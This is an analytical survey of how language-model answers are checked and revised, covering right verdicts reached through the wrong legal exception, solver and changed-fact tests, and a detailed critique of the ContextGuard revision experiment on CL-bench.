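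GPT-5.4, the best model in an updated version of the test, found 37% of the ablations that reviewers had requested, and 31% of its suggestions matched a request. Running it as an agent with tools for searching the paper did not help. Some of the unmatched suggestions may have been good ideas that no reviewer mentioned. The models that judged the matches also agreed only moderately with human judgments.

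Abramovich and Chechik measured how well people plan ablations, but not how well they find missing ones. Ten doctoral students read a paper up to its method section and planned the ablations it should include. The students scored 0.66 on F1, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4, and their plans were more selective. The models often proposed changing minor settings when the authors had replaced a central part of the method.

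GPT-5.4 failed to find most of the missing ablations, even though the prompt for reviewing papers asked for them specifically. This resembles Farrag's result with missing design decisions. But neither study of research papers also tested a general request as a baseline, or gave the models a list of the comparisons each paper needed. The studies show that missing comparisons are hard to find, but not how much a specialist check would improve on a general one.

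## Right conclusions reached through the wrong exception

A shop refuses refunds more than 30 days after delivery, with two exceptions. It refunds (a) defective goods for up to 12 months and (b) goods that arrived late for up to 60 days. On day 45, a customer returns a lamp that arrived late. The customer has since scratched it. A model asked whether the shop owes a refund answers, "Yes, because the lamp is defective."

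The shop does owe a refund, but only because the lamp came late. A scratch made by the customer is not a defect in the goods. A reviewer who checks only whether the verdict is correct will pass the answer.

Errors like this can hide because any one ground is enough for a refund. Let $t$ be the day of the return, and let $D$ and $L$ be true if the goods are defective and if they arrived late. The rules are then

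$$\text{refund} \iff (t\le 30)\ \lor\ (D \land t\le 365)\ \lor\ (L \land t\le 60).$$

Seven of the eight true-or-false combinations of the three grounds lead to a refund, so the verdict is weak evidence of which ground holds. The model wrongly treated $D$ as true. On day 45 this doesn't change the verdict, because the third ground holds anyway. On day 75, or if the lamp had arrived on time, the same mistake would lead the model to grant a refund that the rules don't allow.

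### How often right verdicts rest on faulty reasoning

In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) graded verdicts and reasoning separately. They gave models 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, along with the relevant rules and exceptions. GPT-4o chose the right option for 73.7% of the questions, but only 44.5% of its answers had both the right option and error-free reasoning. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about 40% of its right answers contained a faulty step.

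That figure is probably too high. GPT-4o also did the grading, and when checked against human graders, it accepted only 86% to 94% of sound steps. If it accepts each sound step 90% of the time, independently, it accepts a sound five-step argument only 59% of the time. Errors at that rate could explain GPT-4o's whole gap. Human graders, who marked 30 questions for each of four other models, found gaps of about 10 to 17 points. GPT-4-turbo got 18 of the 30 right, but three of those answers had faulty reasoning, a gap of 10 points. The problem is real but smaller than the automatic grades suggest, at least for these older models.

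Automatic graders can also be too lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored 72% on average for factual correctness but below 40% for legal reasoning. The study found that the automated examiner gave too much credit for style and length, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as near passes.

A simpler approach is to check which legal authority an answer cites. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) did this for several models, including GPT-4o mini. Depending on the model, 32.7% to 63.1% of civil-law responses and 24.0% to 42.4% of criminal-law responses gave the right answer without citing the reference authority. Some of these responses may have cited another provision that also supports the answer. Checking the citation doesn't replace checking the answer, because 15.2% to 21.7% of criminal-law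 responses cited the reference authority and still got the answer wrong.

### A table of every exception

One way to check the ground is to list every exception, split it into its conditions and match each condition with a fact.

| Exception | Condition | Fact | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Defective goods | The goods are defective | The customer scratched the lamp | No |
| (a) Defective goods | No more than 12 months have passed | Day 45 | Yes |
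| (b) Late delivery | The goods arrived late | The lamp arrived late | Yes |
| (b) Late delivery | No more than 60 days have passed | Day 45 | Yes |

Exception (a) fails on its first condition but exception (b) holds, so the answer reaches the right verdict through the wrong exception. The table takes only four rows here, but a tax code would need thousands. Someone also has to find all the exceptions, and some may be far from the main rule.

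The table won't help if the model makes the same mistake when filling it in, by writing "scratched, so defective" in the first row. A model can copy a condition correctly and still misapply it. In an example from *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a small model repeated an exception for spouses in Bangladesh's Penal Code, then chose "siblings" as the answer in two of three runs.

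Facts that people describe indirectly can also be hard to match to a rule's conditions. A customer who writes "it finally turned up last month" has probably reported a late delivery, but not in the rule's words. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested models as judges of Korean customer-support conversations. In 36 cases, the customer described the circumstances for an exception only indirectly, and between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model.

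Experts sometimes disagree about which rule applies. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) examined 66 cases in which a trained system wrongly linked a passage of a French judgment to a legal provision. In 28 of them, the system had found the right area of law but the wrong rule, such as a general article that a special regime displaces. The human annotators had disagreed on 17 of those 28.

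*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test of this kind of table, using bankruptcy law. In the United States, exemptions let a bankrupt person keep certain property, such as a motor vehicle up to a set value. One task asked 13 models to list every exemption that could cover each asset. Another asked for the total value left unprotected after the best use of the exemptions. On the easiest cases, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.52 for the lists and 0.69 for the totals. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but a model can get the total right after missing an exemption that the best plan doesn't use. GPT-5's score for the lists fell from 0.92 on the easiest cases to 0.55 on the hardest.

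Servantez and colleagues also gave the models correct answers to the earlier steps. This usually helped, but four of the six reasoning models became worse at calculating the unprotected total when told which exemptions applied or how much each could protect. The researchers suspect that training teaches these models to reason from start to finish, so a partial solution disrupts them. A correct table may therefore be more useful for checking a finished answer than for writing one.

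### Changing one fact

A changed-fact test alters the case slightly, gets a new verdict from the model in a fresh session, and compares that verdict with the one the rules require.

| Case | Right verdict | Verdict if the scratch counts as a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Original: day 45, late, scratched | Refund under (b) | Refund under (a) |
| Day 75 instead of day 45 | No refund | Refund under (a) |
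| On time instead of late | No refund | Refund under (a) |
| Unscratched instead of scratched | Refund under (b) | Refund only if the model turns to (b) |

The second and third cases expose the mistake. Random test cases would also expose it, but more slowly. If the faulty reasoning and the correct rules agree in 95% of cases, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that they will agree on all 20 cases in a random sample. Changing a fact that the correct ground depends on directly produces a case where the two differ.

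The main drawback is that every changed case needs its own correct verdict. The rest of the case must also be consistent with the change. If the lamp now arrived on time, the customer's complaint about the delay must go too. *PROSE* (2026) changes facts in Chinese criminal cases so that a guilty defendant becomes innocent, and uses a reviewer model to check each change. The reviewer checks whether the other important facts survive, whether the new fact satisfies the intended legal doctrine, whether any contradictory facts remain, and whether the change covers every act that could establish the charge. The last check is needed because a defendant accused of several thefts is still guilty if the new fact excuses only one.

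The test can mislead when two grounds for a refund hold at once. If the lamp were both late and defective, a model that reasoned correctly would still grant the refund on day 45 after either fact was removed. A fresh session may also reason differently from the one that wrote the original answer. The test is therefore better for finding a model's habitual mistakes than for showing how it reached one verdict.

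*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) uses a related test that keeps the facts fixed and changes the law. In one example, a model judges the same facts under the right to private and family life, then under the ban on torture. Two laws can properly lead to the same verdict, so the study relies mainly on cases where the correct verdicts differ.

### Encoding the rules for a solver

A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions holds. Given the refund formula with $t=45$, $D$ false and $L$ true, it can return a refund as the verdict and exception (b) as the ground. The answer gives exception (a) as its ground, which doesn't match. If $t=75$ or $L$ is false instead, the solver returns no refund as the verdict.

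Some programming languages suit this kind of rule particularly well. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes one, Catala, which encodes tax law as general rules that exceptions override. The programmer must state which rule has priority when two might clash.

Solvers are most useful when exceptions have their own exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) uses an invented law under which spacecraft crew need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected, on every run, a 59-year-old who had 1,000 hours but no licence, apparently because it tied the 1,000-hour exemption to age.

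Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right in March and 67 in April, under the same model name. Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68, so newer models may not share this weakness. The solver also got all 68, but the answer key came from the same encoded rules the solver runs, so its score shows only that it ran them correctly.

Simpson and colleagues also tested their system on 949 cases from LegalBench, an established set of legal tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and the solver applied the rules. Together they got 94.8% of verdicts right, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet alone and 92.6% for Opus 4.7 alone. The comparison somewhat favours the solver because its developers could add expert guidance and refine their hints on other cases from the same tasks. Simpson and colleagues work for the company that makes the system. They graded only the verdicts, so the results don't show whether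 the reasoning behind them improved.

A solver cannot correct a fact that was entered wrongly. If someone enters the scratch as a defect, the solver will report both exceptions on day 45 and wrongly grant a refund on day 75. It also cannot apply subjective standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", so Servantez and colleagues had to leave out exemptions that depend on them.

### When the model writes the program

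Encoding a rulebook by hand takes expert time, so several studies had the model write the program. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 100 invented tax cases based on simplified sections of US tax law. The model either calculated the tax itself or translated the law and the facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. A case counted as unanswered if the program failed to run properly.

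| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, Prolog program | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, Prolog program | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, two direct answers that agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |

Prolog reduced the number of wrong answers from both models, but GPT-5 also gave 23 fewer right answers with it. Asking GPT-5 twice and accepting only matching answers produced fewer wrong answers and more right ones than using Prolog. Jurayj and colleagues also estimated the cost of tax penalties, overpayments and unanswered cases. By that measure Prolog was cheaper for GPT-5, at $123 per case against $219 for two matching answers, but the margin of error on the $219 figure was $270.

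The program does record which rules it used, so a person can check the ground. Two matching answers don't provide that evidence, because a model could call the scratch a defect both times.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) found equally mixed results across tax, airline, immigration and housing rules. On the hardest tax calculations, GPT-5.1 scored 44.0% with Prolog and 15.9% without it, but on yes-or-no tax questions, Prolog lowered its score from 54.0 to 20.2. These hard sets contain only about 30 cases each, so the scores are imprecise.

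They then examined hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the faulty programs applied the wrong rule, which the solver executes as reliably as the right one. In tax calculations, the most common fault was encoding the wrong facts, which accounted for 42% to 52% of failures.

This analysis leaves out programs that reached the right verdict by the wrong rule. Some of the benchmark's own reference programs may have that fault, because Dou, Brena and colleagues kept programs that ran and gave the known answer, and people checked only some of them. On a yes-or-no question, a program based on the wrong provision could easily give the right answer.

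A model's explanation can also contradict the solver. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) combined models with a solver that applies encoded rules on when Dutch insolvency law lets someone undo a transaction that harmed creditors. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the right verdict in only six or seven of ten cases. In one case, the solver correctly rejected a legal presumption because the transaction took place in 2005, more than a year before the 2009 bankruptcy. The explanation written by a Mistral model relied on the presumption anyway, so a reader would see the wrong ground.

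### Prompts that describe the fault

For rule systems, as for data analysis, Jin and colleagues add criteria to ContextGuard's general audit, which is cheaper than a solver. The criteria cover:

- exact definitions and terminology
- exceptions and boundary conditions
- numerical or symbolic conditions
- decision procedures that the rules require
- invented rules that the material does not support
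- rules applied too strictly or too loosely

For the refund answer, the criteria on exceptions and on loosely applied rules should lead the model to question the scratch, but they do not require it to list every exception or try a changed case. With the full ContextGuard system, Qwen3.5-4B solved 18 of CL-bench's 92 legal and regulatory tasks, up from 17 unaided. It improved more on game rules, from 5 to 14 of 137 tasks. These results do not isolate the effect of the criteria.

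Describing the fault can make a model overcorrect. Simpson and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that warned about chains of exceptions and told it to evaluate each exemption independently. On the spacecraft cases, its wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but its wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20. Some of those applicants had 499 flight hours when the rule required 500. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. GPT-5.4, which had made no mistakes with the ordinary prompt, made one with the new prompt. Simpson and colleagues tested only one such prompt, so another wording might work better.

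Mishra and colleagues added definitions of common reasoning errors to a self-correction prompt. This raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 48.6% to 52.6% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 61.5% to 59.8%. Both models did better when asked to reason step by step, without self-correction.

### Whether a right verdict is enough

The customer with the lamp gets a refund whichever exception the answer cites. If nobody reads or reuses the reason, correcting it may achieve little, and the revision could make a correct verdict wrong.

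The reason matters more when a shop uses the same model for thousands of returns. A model that treats customers' scratches as defects will keep granting refunds for up to a year instead of 30 days. Even in a single case, the wrong written reason might lead the shop to record the lamp as defective and claim its cost from the manufacturer.

Some decisions also require accurate reasons. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons, at least on request. Suppose an applicant's short employment history justifies refusing a loan, but the lender cites existing debt instead. The applicant might pay off the debt, apply again and be refused again.

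A person may also want to challenge the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a changed-fact result can support a challenge if the rules forbid considering that fact, such as race, and the result is robust enough to justify a review. A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether such a fact affected it.

In legal work, the citation is part of what the client needs. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) warns that a wrong citation can reach a court filing and lead to sanctions. Accuracy scores treat that error as no worse than an unnecessary review. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) grades answers in more detail by comparing a model's conclusion on each legal issue with the judge's. For a claim about money, the model must correctly state both the amount and the date from which interest runs.

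Correcting the stated reason in one answer may not correct the model's reasoning in later cases. If a revision replaces "defective" with "late" in the refund answer, the customer gets an accurate explanation, but the same model might still grant a refund for a scratched lamp on day 75.

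## Turning detected faults into a better answer: the ContextGuard experiment

Correcting the refund answer requires changing only one word, but a model revising it will usually rewrite the whole answer and may change other parts too. ContextGuard's revision prompt therefore lists both what the revision should change (the fix set) and what it must leave alone (the protection set). Jin and colleagues tested this design on all 1,899 CL-bench tasks.

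### From reminder to final answer

The same model carries out every step, guided only by prompts:

1. The prompt reminds the model to reread all the instructions in the task material, and repeats the final request.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. The model audits the draft against the material and fills in four lists: parts of the answer that are right ($Q_A$), facts it used correctly ($Q_B$), items it may have missed ($Q_C$) and items that may be wrong ($Q_D$).
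4. A specialist check, which depends on the task's category, lists the requirements that the draft satisfies ($O$) and those it violates ($E$).
5. ContextGuard merges the six lists into a fix set $F$ and a protection set $P$.
6. If $F$ is empty, the draft becomes the final answer. Otherwise the model revises the draft once, with both sets in its prompt.
7. A final guard compares the revision with the draft and returns the draft if the revision looks destructive.

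The two sets are

$$F = Q_C \cup Q_D \cup E, \qquad P = Q_A \cup Q_B \cup O .$$

For the scratched lamp, a good audit would put "the shop owes a refund" in $Q_A$, "the return came on day 45" in $Q_B$ and "a customer's scratch is not a defect" in $Q_D$. The revision would then keep the verdict but change the reason. The equations allow an item to be in both sets, as the five-minute limit was in the pie recipe.

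The guard checks for three signs of damage: the revision is much shorter than the draft, it drops or contradicts something in $P$, or it loses a structure such as a table or numbered list. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the guard rejected a revision, so the guard's contribution is unknown.

### How the judge graded the answers

Most of the results come from Qwen3.5-4B, which always produced the most likely next token, so each version of the system ran once. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger open model, was the judge and voted three times on each requirement.

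When Jin and colleagues regraded the same answers, about 92% of the requirement verdicts and 97% of the whole-task verdicts stayed the same. At the whole-task rate, regrading alone would change the results of about 57 tasks. On a sample, the judge's verdicts matched those of GPT-5.1, CL-bench's usual grader, more than 90% of the time.

The published judge prompt contains the answer and one requirement but has no place for the task material, so the judge can't check a number against a source table unless the requirement includes that number.

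One of the four cases that Jin and colleagues publish in detail raises doubts about the grading. The model had to list what varied and what stayed constant in a set of descriptions of a person pushing boxes. The answer had to be in plain text, with three to five bullets under each numbered item. The baseline answer failed the plain-text requirement, apparently because it used asterisks to bold its headings. ContextGuard's final answer has the same asterisks, but the judge passed it.

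The final answer also adds notes under each item, such as a remark that large size "applies to all objects described". The answer breaks the rule on bullets whether or not these notes count as bullets, because the item on direction of movement has six with them and the item on types of object has only two without them. The judge passed that too and counted the task as solved. Errors like these could favour any method that pads its answers, and the published agreement rates don't measure that.

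### The main results

| Tasks | 4B model, unaided | 4B, Self-Refine | 4B, ContextGuard | 9B model, unaided | 9B, ContextGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.64% | 10.48% | 13.85% | 10.43% | 15.80% |
| Domain knowledge | 9.80% | 11.76% | 14.48% | 11.31% | 17.65% |
| Rule systems | 9.90% | 10.42% | 13.07% | 10.25% | 14.13% |
| Procedures | 9.13% | 9.34% | 14.01% | 10.62% | 16.14% |
| Empirical tasks | 9.55% | 9.05% | 13.57% | 7.54% | 13.57% |

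*Share of tasks solved. The models are Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B.*

ContextGuard raised the number of tasks the 4B model solved from 183 to 263, and the number the 9B model solved from about 198 to 300. With ContextGuard, the 4B model solved more tasks than the 9B model did unaided. Jin and colleagues did not test Self-Refine or versions of ContextGuard with parts removed on the 9B model, so the evidence about why the method works comes only from the 4B model.

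The gains ranged from 2.7 to 5.8 points and appeared at every input length. Jin and colleagues write that Self-Refine "collapses" on inputs above 32,000 tokens, but that group has only 133 tasks. The unaided model solved 7 of them, Self-Refine 4 and ContextGuard 11. The three-task difference between Self-Refine and the unaided model is too small to show that generic revision fails on long inputs.

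### Repairs and breakages

Self-Refine solved more tasks than the baseline, but it also ruined many answers that were right. Jin and colleagues report that it solved 199 tasks, 74 of which the baseline had failed. The other 125 must be among the 183 that the baseline had solved, so Self-Refine broke 58 of those. The same subtraction shows that ContextGuard broke 60, which matches the published count.

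| Method | Newly solved, of 1,716 failures | Broken, of 183 passes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 74 (4.3%) | 58 (31.7%) | 16 |
| ContextGuard | 140 (8.2%) | 60 (32.8%) | 80 |
| ContextGuard without the audit's protection lists | 108 (6.3%) | 88 (48.1%) | 20 |

ContextGuard outperformed Self-Refine entirely because it repaired more tasks, even though it also broke slightly more. That higher breakage is hard to reconcile with part of Jin and colleagues' explanation, that Self-Refine does worse because it treats the whole answer as free to edit. Most of the extra repairs were on tasks where the original answer had missed two or three requirements. ContextGuard solved 59 of these and Self-Refine solved 20. On tasks with a single miss, ContextGuard solved 68 and Self-Refine solved 52.

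A paired test shows which of these net gains could easily be luck. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the new method solves and $c$ the number that only the old one solves. McNemar's test, which Jiang and colleagues use in its exact form to compare models, asks whether the two numbers differ by more than coin flips would allow. For large counts, it comes close to

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

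where a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. ContextGuard's gain over the baseline gives $80/\sqrt{200}$, or about 5.7. Self-Refine's gives $16/\sqrt{132}$, or about 1.4, so its small gain may be chance.

The 60 breakages are an imperfect measure of damage from revision. Each was counted by comparing ContextGuard's final answer with a baseline draft written without the reminder, but ContextGuard revises a new draft written with the reminder. A task can therefore count as broken because the new draft was worse than the baseline before any revision. Some of the 60 may also come from inconsistent grading by the judge.

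The full movement of tasks looks less favourable than the total:

| Requirements missed by the baseline | Tasks | Fewer misses afterwards | Same range | More misses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | – | 123 | 60 |
| 1 | 243 | 68 | 77 | 98 |
| 2–3 | 567 | 144 | 301 | 122 |
| 4–8 | 700 | 187 | 472 | 41 |
| More than 8 | 206 | 67 | 139 | – |

After revision, an answer that had missed one requirement was more likely to miss more requirements than to pass. Chance explains part of this, because any new draft will improve some answers and worsen others, and a nearly perfect answer has more room to get worse than to get better. But targeted revision is meant to fix these near misses, and it fixed 28% of them.

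ContextGuard fixed 34.3% of the requirements the baseline had missed and broke 9.3% of those it had met. Because the baseline had met about three quarters of the 31,607 requirements, these rates amount to roughly 2,800 requirements fixed and 2,200 broken.

### Whether the gain would carry over to a stronger model

A method that breaks a third of the passing answers can still raise the score of a model that rarely passes. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same accounting as Zhang to find the point at which gains and losses cancel. Let $r$ be the share of failures that a method repairs and $h$ the share of passes that it breaks. The method breaks even when the starting score is

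$$p^{*} = \frac{r}{r+h}.$$

$p^{*}$ is about 20% with ContextGuard's rates of 8.2% and 32.8%, and about 12% with Self-Refine's rates. GPT-5.1 solved 22.55% of CL-bench unaided in the July tests, so ContextGuard would lower that model's score by about one point if its rates stayed the same.

The rates probably would not stay the same. Reitich found that they depend on the models, the instruction and the information in the prompt. When Llama 3.2 was shown Mistral's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, it corrected 32 of its own 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 and spoiled 10 of 173. A stronger model would probably also spoil fewer right answers on CL-bench than a 4B model does. The 9B model's larger gain is encouraging, but it started from almost the same score as the 4B model.

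### What each part contributes

To see how much the parts matter, Jin and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Part removed | Score | Tasks solved | Fewer than the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.85% | 263 | – |
| Specialist checks | 12.84% | 244 | 19 |
| Reminder | 12.22% | 232 | 31 |
| The audit's protection lists | 11.06% | 210 | 53 |
| The whole audit | 10.53% | 200 | 63 |

The specialist checks add about one point, less than any other part. Without them, ContextGuard still solved 45 more tasks than Self-Refine. Most of its advantage therefore comes from the reminder, the general audit and the protection lists, none of which is tailored to the kind of task.

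Removing the specialists loses 19 tasks, removing the reminder loses 31, and removing the whole audit loses 63. These losses total 113, but the full system beats the baseline by only 80 tasks, so the parts must overlap, and the losses can't be added up as shares of the gain. For example, a model that has just reread its instructions may avoid a format error that the format checker would otherwise have caught.

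Jin and colleagues report no significance test for the 19-task difference. By the formula above, it is significant only if removing the specialists changed the results of fewer than about 94 tasks. Adding Self-Refine to the baseline changed 132 results, and adding ContextGuard changed 200. Removing only the specialists might change fewer, so the effect could be real, but the published totals aren't enough to tell. Tasks that share a context also tend to pass or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

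The evidence for a loss from removing the audit is much stronger. Even in the least favourable case, where the two versions solved no tasks in common, $z$ would be about 2.9.

Zhong and colleagues ran each of their methods three times on the same benchmark and report standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.7 points. The largest was for unaided Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family as the one Jin and colleagues used. A one-point difference between two single runs is well within that range.

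There is also no breakdown of the 19 tasks by category. ContextGuard uses a separate format or procedure checker on 1,134 tasks, and on the other 765 it only adds criteria to the audit. The whole effect could come from that checker, in which case the experiment would provide no evidence about gate conditions, comparisons or exceptions.

### Protection by request and by rule

Removing the protection lists raised breakages from 60 to 88 and cut new solutions from 140 to 108. Telling the model what to keep therefore appears to help it both preserve good answers and complete repairs. This is the experiment's best evidence for the idea behind ContextGuard, but three details weaken it.

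First, the version without protection scores 11.06%, or 210 tasks, in the table of removed parts, but 203 tasks in the table of breakages. Second, that version failed to produce 39 answers, which all counted as unsolved. If these failures fell at random, they would account for only about four of the breakages, but in the worst case they could explain all 28 extra breakages.

Third, the two versions hardly differ on single requirements. The version without protection broke 9.5% of the requirements the baseline had met, and the version with protection broke 9.3%. Their net gains differ by about 66 requirements out of 31,607, but by 60 tasks. Strict scoring makes this possible, but the benefit then depends on which tasks a small number of changes happened to fall in.

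The protection set is also only an instruction, which the model can ignore. In the pie case, it listed a jar of honey from the required shop as correct and included an instruction not to remove it. The model replaced the honey with strawberry jam in its revision, and the guard accepted the change. The pie still passed, since any product from the shop's list was acceptable. The version without protection kept the honey.

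*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) takes a stricter approach to repairing the optimisation problems that models write, such as choosing how much of each product to make for the highest profit. It turns each suspected error into a contract that lists the places a repair may edit, the effect it should have and the content it must preserve. A program then checks the edit against the contract. In one example, the repair reverses a single inequality sign to give $5B \ge 2A$ and leaves the coefficients, profits and capacity limit unchanged.

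This works because an optimisation problem has separate fields that a program can compare before and after. Most CL-bench answers are prose, where an instruction such as "keep the tentative tone" doesn't correspond to a field. A program could still protect some parts of these answers, such as a table's headings, a list of codes or the values in a structured order.

Protecting the right content doesn't ensure that the model repairs the rest. Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B, an earlier model about the same size as the one in ContextGuard. Even when told about every violation, it met all the rules in only 32.4% of cases. When the task was to reach an exact word count, it succeeded in 7.1%.

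The choice of reviser matters more than the quality of the draft in such tests. Starting from identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 points more often than the other small models it was compared with. Some models barely respond to precise requests; Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, typically left the word count unchanged when asked to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty. ContextGuard allows only one revision, and its fix set may be wrong, so a weak reviser could hide much of the value of a good specialist check.

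### Which kinds of requirement improved

Jin and colleagues also sorted the requirements by what they test, and compared failure rates before and after ContextGuard.

| Kind of requirement | Unaided | ContextGuard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, audience and persona | 24.78% | 21.75% | −3.03 points |
| Conditional rules | 20.40% | 17.59% | −2.81 points |
| Format and wording | 26.01% | 23.64% | −2.37 points |
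| Calculation, verification and standards | 31.92% | 29.71% | −2.21 points |
| Procedure and coordination of agents | 24.65% | 24.39% | −0.26 points |

The procedure group improved least, although it has its own checker. Conditional rules, the group closest to exceptions, improved by nearly three points with only extra criteria in the audit. These figures compare the whole system with the unaided model, so the reminder or the general audit could have produced either result. Isolating the specialists' effect would require the same table for the version without them.

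The number of procedural tasks solved rose from 43 to 66 out of 471, even though the model did not get better at meeting procedural requirements. These tasks also have requirements about format, tone and calculation, and improvements on those probably explain the increase.

The rise was also uneven. On workflows that coordinate several agents, ContextGuard solved 37 of 229 tasks, up from 22. On operating procedures, it solved 26 of 185, up from 13. On instructional procedures, such as recipes, it solved 3 of 57, down from 8. This was the only one of 18 subcategories to get worse, and a loss of five tasks in one of them could be chance. Two others, science and mathematical formalism, didn't change.

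### The published cases

The published cases don't show a specialist clearly catching any of the three headline faults: a broken gate condition, a missing comparison and a misapplied exception.

The flood plan comes closest to showing a specialist at work. After the format checker flagged the order of sections, the revision moved the instructions for other agents to the front, but none of the requirement results shown for the case concerns that order. One requirement that the revision newly met was to use the city's map data, and the general audit had called for references to that data. The draft already obeyed the grid gate.

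This case also shows how much ContextGuard depends on the category label it takes from CL-bench. The label kept the procedure checker from being used on a task full of gates. A real user's request has no label, so a model or a person would have to supply one. Jin and colleagues did not test how ContextGuard performs when the label is wrong.

The pie recipe belongs to instructional procedures, the only subcategory where ContextGuard did worse than the unaided model. Only the general audit seems to have caught the recipe's five-minute error. According to the judge, the baseline answer contained no dessert recipe and failed 10 of the 15 requirements. With the reminder alone, the answer failed two.

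Some of ContextGuard's gain may come from fixing answers like that one, much as Chen and colleagues traced gains on short-answer tests to readability. Jin and colleagues don't report how many baseline answers were blank or unusable, so the size of this effect on CL-bench is unknown.

They also describe the version without protection as breaking the pie's ban on baking and chilling, but the draft it revised already called for an hour in the refrigerator. The only earlier answer to pass that requirement was the baseline, which contained no recipe. The revision therefore failed to finish a repair, but it did not break anything the draft had got right.

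The rule-system case is a turn in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. The model plays a nervous newcomer who must choose one spell while the other players shout conflicting advice. The baseline missed one of 13 requirements because it didn't show awareness that healing spells are limited. The draft written after the reminder met all 13. The audit nevertheless listed 12 possible faults, including too little gratitude and too little self-blame.

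The version without protection then revised this passing draft and lost the tentative tone that the task required. The full version kept the tone and passed. The case fairly illustrates what a protection set can do, but ContextGuard's own audit created the risk of losing the tone. A system that stopped at the reminder would have solved the task with less work.

The reminder produced most of the improvement in the three cases where its effect is visible. The baseline answers missed 17 requirements in total, and the drafts written after the reminder missed 5. Jin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. They don't report a score for the reminder draft alone, though stopping there would be the alternative to the full system that uses the least compute.

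### Related results on the same benchmark

No published replication of ContextGuard appears to exist, and it has been tried only on the two small Qwen models. The closest independent evidence is the July study by Zhong and colleagues, whose method is to list requirements before drafting.

Generic revision helped as little there as Self-Refine did with the 4B model. With GPT-5.1, the baseline scored 22.55%, critique without a list of requirements 22.67%, self-reflection 23.02%, and the full method 28.14%. Self-reflection generated about 94,500 tokens per task, slightly more than the full method's 91,600, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the full method's higher score. The ContextGuard experiment has no such control. ContextGuard makes three or four model calls per task, compared with three for Self-Refine, and its longer prompts, which include the lists, also add computation.

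Zhong and colleagues also provide more evidence on how much checking adds once the model knows the requirements. With the requirements listed in the prompt and no revision, GPT-5.1 scored 26.09%. Revising without a separate check raised this only to 26.30%, while a revision guided by an item-by-item check reached 28.14%. That check uses requirements found in the particular task, whereas ContextGuard's specialists start from a general description of the category.

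Timing also affected the score, which fell to 23.67% when GPT-5.1 wrote its draft before listing the requirements. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because a finished draft already has a structure, and it is easier to fix a field than to reorganise the answer. ContextGuard also checks only after the draft exists, although the reminder it gives beforehand may have some of the same effect as listing the requirements first.

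Even the better method left most tasks unsolved, but usually not because it had overlooked a requirement. The model's own list included 83% of the requirements that its answers still failed to meet.

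## Where the checks come from: category lists, task lists and generated programs

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a manual for logging events requires the log to contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if the stream skips a reserved event number. The user asks only for a log of anomalies. A model that records the gap as "missing_id" has found the anomaly but broken the rule. A verifier will catch this fault only if something on its list leads it to check for the flag. The list can be fixed for the whole category of task, drawn up for this particular task, or written by a model as a set of conditions in a program.

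### Fixed lists for a category

A fixed list takes little work because it is written once and reused for every later task in the category. For example, the procedure checker that Jin and colleagues built always checks whether the logging is complete. That might lead a model to look up the logging rules and find the flag. The list can't include the flag because it differs from one manual to the next.

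A list of checks can be more exact when it covers a narrow category. Reddy and colleagues could write a precise baggage rule because their programs served one airline with one policy. A list for all procedural tasks has to suit both flood plans and pie recipes, so it stays vague and includes items, such as hand-offs between agents, that many tasks don't need.

Zhong and colleagues found that a task-independent list raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench from 22.55% to 23.80%, or to 24.00% when the model also checked and repaired its draft against the list. ContextGuard's lists differ by category, so they are more specific than this list but less specific than one made for a single task. Nobody seems to have compared the three kinds of list directly.

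### Lists drawn from the task

Zhong and colleagues' own method has the model write a list for each task before it answers:

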